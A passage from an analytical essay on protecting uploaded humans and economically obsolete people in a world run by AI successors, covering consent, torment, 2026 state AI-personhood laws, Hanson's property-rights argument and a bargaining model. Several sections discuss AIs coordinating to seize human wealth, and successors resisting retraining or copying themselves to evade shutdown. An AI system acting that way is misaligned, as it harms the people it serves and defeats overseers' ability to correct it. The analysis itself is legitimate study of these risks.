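Early scans might produce damaged minds. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, argues that if it is wrong to switch off a biological patient in some condition, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. We might then have to maintain large numbers of emulation "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them until someone can repair them would cost far less. Pausing is probably right for a patient in constant pain, but an upload with a poor memory who enjoys her days has as good a claim to continue as anyone.

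Control over copying protects an uploaded person from having other versions of herself suffer, and it also keeps her consent to anything else meaningful. Suppose she would refuse a contract 99 times out of 100 and sign only in an unusual mood. An operator who offers it to 300 copies of her in varied circumstances has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one signature. He can then delete the other copies and truthfully say that she agreed. Karnofsky would let digital people copy themselves, provided each copy gets its own long contract and owes its maker nothing. That seems right, since a copy, like a child, cannot consent to its own creation.

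An uploaded person would also need mental privacy. Software that could read the file storing her mind might reveal which threat would frighten her most or how little she would accept in a negotiation. If her hosts had such software, she could not safely dislike them, let alone plan to leave.

She should also control any editing of her mind. Sandberg's essay *Morphological Freedom*, first given as a talk in 2001, defends a right to modify one's own body. He treats this as an extension of the right to one's own body, so it also forbids others from imposing changes. The essay is mostly about biological bodies, but an upload's body and mind are parts of one program, so the argument seems stronger for uploads.

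Editing an uploaded person's mind can make her approve of the edit, as it would if her hosts rewrote her desires to fit the life they gave her. Only her agreement beforehand should count, and even that might rest on a poor guess about what the change would be like. One safeguard would be to make every major edit temporary at first. After a month, the system would restore her old preferences, leave her memories of the month in place, and let her decide whether to reinstate the edit.

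An uploaded person would also need contact with people outside, as Acevedo's wish to talk to his biological self suggests. Friends could tell her the real date, notice if she had changed, and complain on her behalf. Karnofsky's regulations require the operator to tell each digital person what her situation is and how to reach key people. She would also need another host to move to, a file that runs on both hosts' machines, and a way to make the first host delete the data it holds on her.

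### Torment

Freedom from forced labour may be fairly easy to secure if successors have better workers. Torment is harder to rule out because it needs no economic motive. A careless engineer might cause it, as happens at Acevedo's first awakening. A sadist might inflict it for pleasure, or a blackmailer might threaten to torment a copy of somebody's mother.

A biological victim eventually faints or dies, but someone tormenting an upload could remove both limits and restart her whenever he liked. Running her at high speed would also prolong her suffering. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that when the length of an experience matters morally, we should count the time that passes for the person having it. If an upload running at 1,000 times human speed developed an agonising fault in her simulated body on Friday evening, and nobody noticed for 60 hours, she would suffer for almost seven years.

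Seizure could be worse for the upload than destruction, although a budget can reasonably count them as a single hazard because either one ends the retirement. Destruction would take away only the good years she would have had, while seizure could also bring very bad ones. The woman who gave herself a 40 per cent chance of a thousand-year upload expected 400 good years from it. If a year of torment is as bad as one of those years is good, a one-in-2,500 chance of a million such years cancels the benefit. If torment is ten times as intense, a one-in-25,000 chance is enough to cancel it.

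Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below those figures. An indifferent successor would have no reason to torment her and would probably reuse the hardware, so most failures of protection should end in deletion. But the calculation shows that a reliable way to stop may be worth more to her than a guarantee of more years, because it limits how bad the worst outcome can be.

### When one protection weakens another

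Backups make accidental death less likely but theft more likely. For example, an upload might be paused and exist only as stored copies, each with a 10 per cent chance a year of being destroyed and a 0.5 per cent chance of being stolen, independently of the others. If any copy survived the year, her trustees would use it to replace the lost ones. The table gives the chances of accidental death and theft over a century.

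| How they store her | She is lost | Someone steals a usable copy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Almost certain | 39% |
| Two copies | 63% | 63% |
| Three copies | 10% | 78% |
| Five copies | 0.1% | 92% |
| Five pieces, any two of which can rebuild her | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The arrangement in the last row uses secret sharing, a cryptographic method in which a single piece reveals nothing. The figures assume that her trustees make new pieces each year, so a piece stolen one year is useless the next. This is clearly better than storing whole copies, if the trustees do not collude. It does not protect an upload while she is running, because her parts have to be together in one place to interact.

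Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could in principle hide a running mind from the machine's owner, though it requires far more computing. An upload who held her own key would have privacy from her host. But a kidnapper could use the same method to torment a stolen copy on rented machines without the police or the machines' owner being able to see it. Giving trustees a spare key would allow a rescue, but it would also let them read her mind.

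Resets could make a society stable as well as docile. Karnofsky mentions "digital resets" that stop certain changes, which might keep a civilisation the same indefinitely if its members never aged or died. The founders of a virtual town could have it return to an earlier state whenever anyone tampered with its bill of rights. That would defeat a coup, but a dictator could use the same system to defeat reform by returning his opponents to a time before they had organised, with no memory of having tried. Even well-meaning founders make mistakes, and residents who discovered one would forget it when the town reset. Resetting the town's rules but not people's memories would be much safer, particularly if anyone who disliked the rules could leave.

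In Karnofsky's account, operators must stop running any upload who asks to stop existing. That achieves little if somebody can restart her from a stored copy. The copy might date from before she wanted to die, and she would then have good reason to object to a second deletion. A right to die therefore has to include deleting stored copies before anyone runs them. Even that right doesn't protect her from someone who steals a copy. The biological Acevedo wants every copy of himself deleted, but millions are in use and one is on a probe that has left the solar system.

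Many assisted-dying laws impose a waiting period, which guards against a passing mood. But for an uploaded person running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-day wait would last almost three years. It would be better to pause her as soon as she asked to die and wake her later, in comfort and at ordinary speed, to see whether she still wanted to. Her file could be stolen while she was paused, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

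### How an outsider could check

An inspector visiting a company that hosts uploads can ask the residents how they are, but if the company had edited them, they might praise it sincerely. The company could also show her one contented copy of each person and mistreat other copies elsewhere.

If the emulation always gives the same results from the same starting point, an inspector can test its records. The company would store the resident's state at regular intervals, along with everything that reached her from outside. The inspector would choose a stretch at random, run it again, and check whether the result matched the records. But the resident would live through that stretch again, so an inspector who suspected torture could confirm it this way only by repeating it.

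It would be kinder to move the resident to a neutral machine for a conversation with old friends, who might notice missing memories or changed affections that a stranger would overlook. The inspector could also compare the site's electricity use with what its declared residents need, although a company that ran other software could attribute even a large difference to that software.

Suffering should be easier to detect in an upload than in less humanlike digital minds, because neuroscientists know something about the brain activity that accompanies pain in humans, and a faithful emulation should show the same patterns. The suffering sensor that Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose could check for those patterns, though editing the upload could make them unreliable. Reading them would also take away some of the uploaded person's mental privacy.

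These checks can give fairly good evidence about a known copy in a known building, but they cannot rule out a stolen copy elsewhere. Bartek Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulations depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. The difficulty of inspection supports his view, since a resident cannot rely on her host's kindness if nobody can check it. A separate problem is who would run the necessary institutions once successors held most of the power.

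### What the law said in 2026

American state legislators have begun to decide who can be a legal person, though not with uploads in mind. Tony Rost's opinion piece *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that at least nine states have introduced or passed laws that deny artificial intelligence consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Rost's June 2026 article lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) shows that it had already become law in April.

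The wording varies a good deal from state to state, and so does its likely effect on an upload.

| State | Status | What it excludes or declares | Would it cover an upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law | No personhood for artificial intelligence or inanimate objects | Probably |
| Utah | Law | No legal personhood for artificial intelligence, inanimate objects or nonhuman organisms | Probably, but arguable |
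| Tennessee | Law | "Person" excludes software programs, computer hardware and machines | Yes, on its face |
| Ohio | Bill | AI systems lack consciousness and self-awareness | If she counts as an AI system |
| Missouri | Bill | AI is nonsentient and cannot own property or be a spouse | If she counts as AI |

The section of the Utah Code headed *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities, including courts, from recognising 11 kinds of thing as legal persons. The list includes artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and astronomical objects. The chapter's definitions (Utah Code, 2024) cover terms such as land and legal personhood but not artificial intelligence. An upload's lawyer could therefore argue that his client's intelligence is human and only her hardware is artificial. The state could answer that she is software, or that the computer she runs on is an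 inanimate object.

The final item on Utah's list is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things, so a program probably belongs to none of them. But the upload would also have trouble showing that she is human. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and species membership usually depends on ancestry and biology, not memory or character. Chalmers's Dave, who has one per cent of his brain replaced each month, would start as a legal person, and Utah's law does not specify which operation, if any, would end that status.

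Tennessee's wording leaves less room for argument, because an upload is a software program, however human she may be. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) already contained the list of exclusions when its sponsors filed it. According to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors also wanted to exclude machines from the definitions of "life" and "natural person", but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person". A Tennessee statute that protects a "person" would presumably not protect an upload unless it defined the word differently.

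KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports on a bill that would bar AI from owning property, marrying or managing a company. If the bill applied to uploads, an uploaded retiree could not own the fund that paid for her hardware. The bill would also make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI caused, which assumes that the AI has an owner.

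The politicians behind these laws mostly want to stop companies from blaming software for the harm it does. Oklahoma's sponsor spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", and the state's House passed his bill 94 to 2. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action on the bill after 21 April. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a similar concern behind a proposal for the state's 2027 session. Washington's sponsor was reacting to a city that had given a river legal rights. Ohio's sponsor said he was confident that AI would never have inner experience because humans bear God's image, but it is far from obvious what that reason implies for a copied human. A sympathetic judge might conclude that none of these legislatures meant to exclude scanned people, but judges often follow clear wording regardless of what legislators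 intended.

The laws may also change before they affect anyone. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a Utah court to find that state's law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. A victory would let a court consider whether an upload was a person, but would not make her one. The Regulatory Review piece suggests adding an expiry date to such laws, so that legislators must reconsider them, or requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

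An exemption for emulations of particular human beings would help uploads more directly, while leaving companies liable for their ordinary software. Legislators could write one now, while everybody it might protect can still vote. If they wait, an upload in Tennessee would have to ask for the exemption without being a legal person, and nobody could sue in the upload's name.

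## Whether property and law would protect people who no longer work

An upload whom the law counted as a person could own a fund and sue anyone who took it. But if successors ran the courts and had no use for her, she would need a reason to expect them to rule in her favour. Robin Hanson offers one that does not depend on their kindness. He thinks successors will need property law themselves and would put it at risk by robbing people like her.

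### Hanson's argument

Hanson made the case for relying on law over values in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared the question to choosing a country to move to, where you would look for work, cheap goods and safety from theft, and would not much care how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values. If you were retiring there, you also wouldn't need to worry whether anyone wanted your skills. Hanson thinks we will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than people, and that our "retirement income" should then buy us a comfortable, if not central, place in their world.

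The argument has roughly these steps:

1. There are many successors, and none is stronger than all the others together. They need law to stop them from robbing one another.
2. The law they use among themselves also protects human owners.
3. If successors took everything that humans owned, each of them would have reason to fear being next. That fear would cost them more than the property was worth.
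4. People own enough when the transition begins to live on afterwards.
5. So people can live on their property even when nobody needs them or likes them, as pensioners do today.

In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops the rest of us from killing pensioners and taking their things. Hanson thinks there are economic reasons too, though pensioners have some advantages that humans would lack. They can vote, and nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner. Successors won't expect to become human, but they might expect to become obsolete if newer minds keep overtaking older ones. Most successors would then have an interest in a rule that protected obsolete minds, and the same rule could protect us.

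Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects humans to become economically obsolete without a massacre. He predicts that artificial minds, and people who upgrade their own, will come to hold most of the wealth and power, and that a series of fundamental legal reforms will accommodate them. He thinks everyone else will have time to prepare, and can retire comfortably, join the AIs by uploading, or do both. They will keep trading as pensioners do, by spending income from property and government benefits. This prediction depends heavily on the transition being slow. It also leaves open how the reforms would affect the property that retirees live on.

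### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post by someone who at first doubted Hanson, explains how law could protect people who have no power. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes. Law is in effect an agreement among a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so anyone strong enough to rob a weak person has to face the group, which is stronger. The weak person is safe as long as the members who hold most of the group's power keep to the agreement, even if she does nothing to enforce it.

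Two things could hold the agreement together without empathy. First, a would-be robber has to recruit a majority before anyone reports him, and everyone he approaches risks punishment for keeping quiet. Second, if a majority did rob one minority, people would expect the next robbery to be easier to organise, so many of the robbers would have to worry about being in the next minority.

A simple model shows how strong this second deterrent has to be. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and successors consider seizing that share and dividing it in proportion to what they already have. Each successor's wealth would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Suppose the seizure also adds q to the chance that any given successor later loses everything. On average, a successor would end up with (1 − q)/(1 − s) times its original wealth, so it gains only if q is smaller than s. The model leaves out the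 cost of fighting and any damage to the economy.

If humans own 90 per cent of everything, successors gain on average from seizing it unless doing so raises their own risk of losing everything by more than 90 percentage points. If humans own 1 per cent, a rise of just over one point is enough to deter them. Humans are therefore in most danger when they have lost their power but are still rich. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough, AIs will at some point coordinate to seize it while continuing to respect one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups that had lost their power but still held much of the wealth.

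Hanson's argument fails if one successor is stronger than all the others put together, because it would not need to worry about alarming them by setting a bad example. Assadi accepts this in *The case for AI property rights*, which is otherwise the fullest recent defence of Hanson's position. His concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

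Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently exceeded 1, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He expects r to be lower in an explosion, because there would be no time to build many more chips or collect much new data. In a post last edited in January 2026, he therefore put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. Assadi also works at Mechanize, as its chief of staff. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026) reports that the company sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. Two of the main optimists about human obsolescence therefore have a business interest in bringing it about.

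### A line that is easy to draw

A commenter on *Retiring Humans* objects that robots could easily band together against humans because the two groups are so clearly different. The post on uncaring AI agrees that a clear difference is dangerous. A robot that proposed robbing humans could expect other robots to join in, so it would be less likely to be punished. The robbery would also frighten other owners less, because humans would look like a special case. A clear line between humans and everybody else is an obvious place to stop, which game theorists call a Schelling point, and it makes q small in the model above.

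Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that many coalitions would be possible besides AIs against humans. He also considers whether AIs might cooperate so well that they no longer needed property law, by reading each other's code or jointly building a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement. But neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party might hide a back door in the bot. A large difference in organisation doesn't have to lead to robbery either. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him. But a government stronger than Amazon protects him, and retirees would have no such government unless successors ran one for them.

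The post on uncaring AI recommends blurring the line between humans and robots. A great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with friendships and trade among them all, would help. Uploads are one such mixture. However, some people want to draw the line more sharply and put uploads on the robot side. Missouri's bill to stop AI from owning property might apply to uploads. When Hanson asked his undergraduates what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges.

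Assadi would instead let AIs own property, so that they have something to lose in a revolution. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would let the two sides develop a habit of small, profitable trades. Assadi says their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas he thinks property rights would protect humans even if nobody wanted their labour.

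Zvi objects that AIs with property rights would invest better than people and end up with all the capital. He adds that AIs without those rights would have difficulty doing business. So even if AIs never rob anyone, humans' share of the world's wealth will probably shrink.

### What happened to idle owners in the past

Assadi's main historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin changed course within a few years. But the Bolsheviks robbed people who produced things, and a peasant who expects to lose the harvest has little reason to plant. Human retirees would produce nothing, so robbing them would reduce output only through the fear it caused among other owners.

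Landlords are a closer comparison. After the Second World War, the Japanese government, under American occupation, made absentee landlords sell their farmland at prices that inflation soon reduced to almost nothing. Most other property stayed secure, and Japan's economy later grew exceptionally fast. Similarly, in the 1530s Henry VIII took the land of the English monasteries, a clearly recognisable class of owners, and the Crown sold much of it to private buyers, who kept it. Most of the monks received pensions. The next king's government also seized the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, but the seizures did not spread to ordinary landowners.

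Other idle owners have done better. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, as Assadi points out, and not even the Mongols or the conquistadors took everything from the people they conquered. But independent India promised its princes annual payments and then abolished those payments in 1971.

The worst cases Assadi discusses involve peoples at very different levels of technology. In Tasmania, British colonists killed much of the native population and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He calls this the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He thinks removing the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma was probably a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers.

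Assadi concludes from this history that AIs are more likely to rob us if a powerful AI society meets ours suddenly than if the two grow together. The Cherokees are an awkward case for him. They had treaties with the federal government and had adopted the kind of farming Thomas Jefferson wanted them to. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, but Georgia ignored the decision. The United States expelled them despite losing some credibility by doing so.

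### How people could lose their property lawfully

Successors could also make retirees poor legally, by changing the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Once machines can fill these roles, institutions may gradually stop serving human interests, even if no one plans a takeover. For instance, a state could use normal procedures to raise taxes on empty land to make room for data centres, and retirees who owned such land might have to sell it.

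The writer L Rudolf L reaches a similar conclusion about capital. He argues that when machines can do any job, money will be better than ever at buying results, people's labour will give them less leverage than ever, and society will have less incentive to care about them. If he is right, property will become most important to people just as they lose the means to defend it. His best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and citizens of many other oil states have fared worse. This suggests that good institutions can survive for decades on income that needs few workers, if they exist before the income arrives.

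In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power because they could destroy things, as well as because others need their work. A society might deliberately keep some of that destructive power widely spread, just as people started going to the gym when their jobs no longer kept them fit. Zvi, agreeing with Kulveit, replies that humans' share of useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero, so their threats would not work. This reply is even stronger for uploads, since whoever runs the hardware can pause them.

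Hanson's book on ems called it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans would become retirees in a world of ems, especially if ems shared their legal and financial systems. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan worried that laws might change very fast in such a world, because ems would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. Hanson answered that he had offered a hope and not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which he expected to last a year or two.

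Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations in a year. If ems run at 1,000 times human speed, as Hanson expects, and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, a year contains only 40. At a risk of 0.5 per cent per generation, the chance of expropriation is then 18 per cent in one year and 33 per cent in two, which is still alarming for anyone living at ordinary speed. But an uploaded retiree who could afford to run as fast as the ems would live 5,000 subjective years, on average, before expropriation. Nobody knows whether 0.5 per cent is close to the true risk. Caplan's argument still shows that a legal system must be extraordinarily stable to protect slow people from fast ones.

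### A smaller share of a larger economy

Trammell and Patel mostly discuss what happens if property rights hold. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income, and workers the rest. Extra equipment is less useful without more workers to use it, so when the rich accumulate more, returns fall and wages rise, which limits inequality. Trammell and Patel argue that if robots could do all the work, extra capital would stay useful and its owners would eventually receive all the income. Nearly everything would then belong to the people who started out richest, saved most and invested best.

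Zvi replies that this assumes far too much, including that humans will keep owning the capital and that their property rights will last indefinitely. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to claiming ownership of the sea by showing it a card written in crayon. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it implausible that such a capable AI would stay under human control and follow our present property laws. These are good reasons to doubt the forecast, but it is still worth asking how well people could live on a shrinking share if their property turned out to be secure.

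Suppose the economy grows by 30 per cent a year and humans' share of it falls by a fifth each year. Their income is multiplied by 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04, so it rises by 4 per cent a year. In general, their income rises as long as the economy grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. The table assumes that humans start out owning everything, that their number stays the same, that the energy supply grows by only 10 per cent a year, and that owners can buy energy in proportion to their share of the economy.

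| Years | Size of the economy | Humans' share | Humans' income | Energy per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 2,400 watts |
| 10 | 14 | 11% | 1.5 | 670 watts |
| 20 | 190 | 1.2% | 2.2 | 190 watts |
| 30 | 2,600 | 0.12% | 3.2 | 52 watts |

After 30 years, humans have about an eight-hundredth of the economy and more than three times their original income. That income buys more of most things but far less energy. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, which it gets from food, so a biological person could not live on 52 watts. An upload could live on 52 watts at more than twice human speed if her hardware were as efficient as a brain. Uploading might therefore become the only affordable way to retire, and even people who doubted they would survive it would be under great pressure to upload.

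Land is like energy in this respect. Hanson admits in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that richer newcomers could outbid your descendants for property with a sea view, so it can be better to have neighbours who don't share your tastes and prefer mountains. Trammell and Patel expect quadrillionaires to compete for the world's most beautiful beach but to ignore family houses around Kansas City. An upload can buy a virtual sea view for very little, but not high social rank, because only a few people can be at the top however rich everybody becomes. This may not bother her much if she cares about her rank among other retirees, but she is unlikely to outbid successors for anything they also want.

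She could protect herself by owning energy supplies and land. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income today, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories have filled the planet. But land is also the easiest thing to tax, because its owner can't move it abroad.

Retirees would have some control over how fast they fell behind successors, because they could choose how much to spend. Suppose every investment earns 30 per cent a year, and a retiree starts out as rich as a successor who reinvests everything. If she spends 26 per cent of her wealth each year, after 30 years she has about 0.12 per cent as much as the successor. If she spends 5 per cent, she has 31 per cent as much, and is about 800 times richer than when she started. But she could not count on earning the same return, because Trammell and Patel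 expect the best investments to be in private companies open only to very large investors, who might well be successors.

### People who own nothing

Many people have nothing to invest. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own, and that 42 per cent owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. People in poor countries would be even worse off. Those countries have been catching up by bringing in equipment that makes their workers more productive, which would stop helping once nobody needed the workers. Foreigners also own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

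Trammell and Patel would tax capital, especially large inheritances, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps with a grant to every baby. Taxing capital requires international agreement because investors can move their money to countries with lower taxes, and rapid growth would let them do so faster. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, they will have twice as much there as in the other after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at a 100 per cent return.

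In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes this part of the essay, including the claim that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Zvi doubts that inequality matters much in itself. He would be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now, and never age, while other people owned galaxies. He agrees, though, that people without capital would starve unless somebody helped them, and that a very small tax would be enough. In year 20 of the table, a tax of 1 per cent of output would give eight billion people about $26,000 a year each in today's money. But people would have to control the government to collect it, and Zvi says that without such leverage they would live on charity.

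In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed a way to spread ownership earlier, called open global investment. One or more companies would develop advanced AI under government regulation, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. The plan would use existing corporate law. It might also make the shares harder to confiscate while human governments still decided such matters, because many countries would have investors to protect. An initial investment of $1,000 that grew 30 per cent a year would be worth $190,000 after 20 years.

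But the people who most need shares are the least able to buy them. A Bangladeshi farm worker with no savings would need somebody to buy shares for her, and if she lost her wages in the second year she would have to sell early. Giving $1,000 in shares to each of the world's poorest two billion people would cost $2 trillion, which is under 2 per cent of one year's world output. Rich countries could afford that. The companies would also need rules against early sale, or the poorest shareholders would soon have no shares again.

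### Whether retirees would deserve their share

Even a well-protected retiree might be keeping resources that would do much more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They find many ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries:

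- They might be much cheaper to keep. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would provide 120 times as much life.
- They might feel more pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal does much to improve them, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Engineers could correct the imbalance.
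- They might have desires that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist.
- They could copy themselves, so that even modest benefits to each would add up to an enormous total.

A simple utilitarian trying to maximise total welfare would have to give these minds everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most people would reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary principles of fairness could also harm humans. Suppose a government divides $100 trillion a year equally among everyone. Eight billion humans would get $12,500 each. If there were also a billion digital minds, and their number doubled every month, everyone's share would fall below $100 a year within ten months. That might be enough for the digital minds, but humans couldn't live on it. The digital minds would also have nearly all the votes, so they could rewrite the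 property laws that Hanson relies on.

People who hold a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, can deny that we have a duty to create super-beneficiaries. Once super-beneficiaries exist, though, they are particular people too, and their claims count like anyone else's. Humans might still claim the right to favour their own kind, as states now favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. Such a right also might not cover uploads, because a principle that favoured humans for their biology would exclude them.

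The objection that supporting retirees is wasteful is weaker for an uploaded retiree than for a biological one, because she may cost much less to support and could share some of the other advantages of digital minds. Small edits to her mind might let her enjoy things more, though too much editing could make it doubtful that she had survived. She would also have to accept limits on copying herself. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, since we would surely regulate human reproduction if anyone could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. Someone who copied herself might have to provide for the copies in advance and share her vote with them.

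Their main proposal is a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. From a utilitarian point of view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because the economy would be so much larger. The compromise does fairly well whichever moral theory is right.

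A split that left humanity 0.01 per cent of the world economy would impoverish nearly everybody if it were imposed at the start. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share equalled what humanity produces now, which would take about 35 years at 30 per cent a year. A fixed minimum income for each existing person, which could later rise with the economy, would protect the retirees better than a percentage, and it would cost the super-beneficiaries almost nothing once they were rich.

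Shulman and Bostrom defend such privileges by pointing out that we already support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The elderly have usually paid for their pensions, and rhinos cannot demand a share of wealth, but the examples do show that people will protect those who would lose out if everything went to whoever could use it most efficiently.

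It is harder to keep the arrangement going once digital minds outnumber and outthink the people it protects. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement. Those minds would protect retirees because they cared about doing so, which comes close to relying on shared values, an approach Hanson thought less important than good law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that shared values would in principle be far better for us, because we gain something by trading with the world economy but would gain much more if its members wanted above all to please us. Shared values and good law can also support each other, since successors who wished retirees well would be less tempted to amend the law against them.

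Designing new minds to want to respect retirees' property and legal rights may itself be wrong. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to parents engineering that respect into a child's genes. Designing a new mind is less like coercion than editing an uploaded person to approve of her treatment, because the new mind has no earlier desires to override. But that doesn't make the arrangement fair, since a designer could produce a contented servant in the same way. A better test is whether the new minds would have good lives and could change the arrangement if they came to reject it. Making the arrangement easier to change, however, would make the retirees less secure.

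## Whether people could bargain for their future while they still have power

People might do better to settle the terms of their retirement before it begins. Early in the posthuman transition, successors would still need things from people, and people could still stop them. With that leverage, people might secure an income and the legal protections they would need as uploads. But successors would have to keep the bargain long after people had lost that leverage.

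### What people have to bargain with

| What people hold | What they can do with it | When it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Refuse to do work that successors need | As machines learn to do each job more cheaply |
| Ownership of computers | Charge for computing, or refuse to supply it | When successors own or can build enough of their own |
| Legal authority | Grant or refuse rights, and set taxes | When courts, police and armies can't work without successors |
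| The ability to halt training or deployment | Stop a system before it becomes dangerous | When the system can copy itself elsewhere, or when too much depends on it |
| The choice of successors' values | Create minds that want retirees to live well | When successors can resist retraining |

Some of this leverage may fade before anyone notices. A government could keep the legal right to switch off the software that runs its hospitals long after doing so would cause more harm than it could accept. The choice of values is different, because successors might keep acting on the values people gave them after people could no longer change those values.

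Bargaining may also be useful only for a limited period. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein point out that people can switch off a weak AI, while one strong enough to overpower humanity may need nothing from people. Serious bargaining is possible only with AIs in between. Salib and Goldstein expect this middle range to be wide and to include most of the important systems in the short and medium term.

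Even then, the AI that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the replacement will not have made the promise. Governments usually honour their predecessors' debts, partly because nobody would lend to them otherwise. Successor AIs would need a similar reason to honour a bargain that earlier AIs had made with people who could no longer offer the successors anything.

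### Why the rising side's promises are hard to believe

Political scientists call this the commitment problem and have studied it mostly as a cause of war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight when both sides could do better by agreeing on a division beforehand and sharing what the war would have destroyed. No court can make a state keep such an agreement, and a state that is growing stronger will later want better terms.

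Powell's model applies to humans and successors as follows:

1. The two sides share an income of 1 each year. Next year's income is worth a fraction δ of this year's, so all present and future income is worth B = 1/(1 − δ).
2. Either side can start a fight. The winner takes all the income from then on, but the fight destroys a fraction d of it.
3. Humans are stronger now, and could expect a total of H from fighting. To keep the peace, successors must offer them at least H.
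4. Successors can give up this year's whole income, which is 1. From next year, they will not accept less than S′, the amount they could then expect from fighting. So the most they can credibly offer is 1 + δ(B − S′).
5. If H is more than that, humans do better to fight at once, even though peace would leave more for everybody.

For example, suppose δ is 0.95, so B is 20, and fighting destroys a fifth of all income. If humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning today, H is 0.7 × 0.8 × 20, or 11.2. If successors' chance of winning will jump from 30 to 90 per cent by next year, S′ is 14.4. Successors can then credibly offer only 6.3, which is less than H, so humans fight. If their chance will rise to only 40 per cent, they can offer up to 13.9, which is more than H and enough to prevent a fight.

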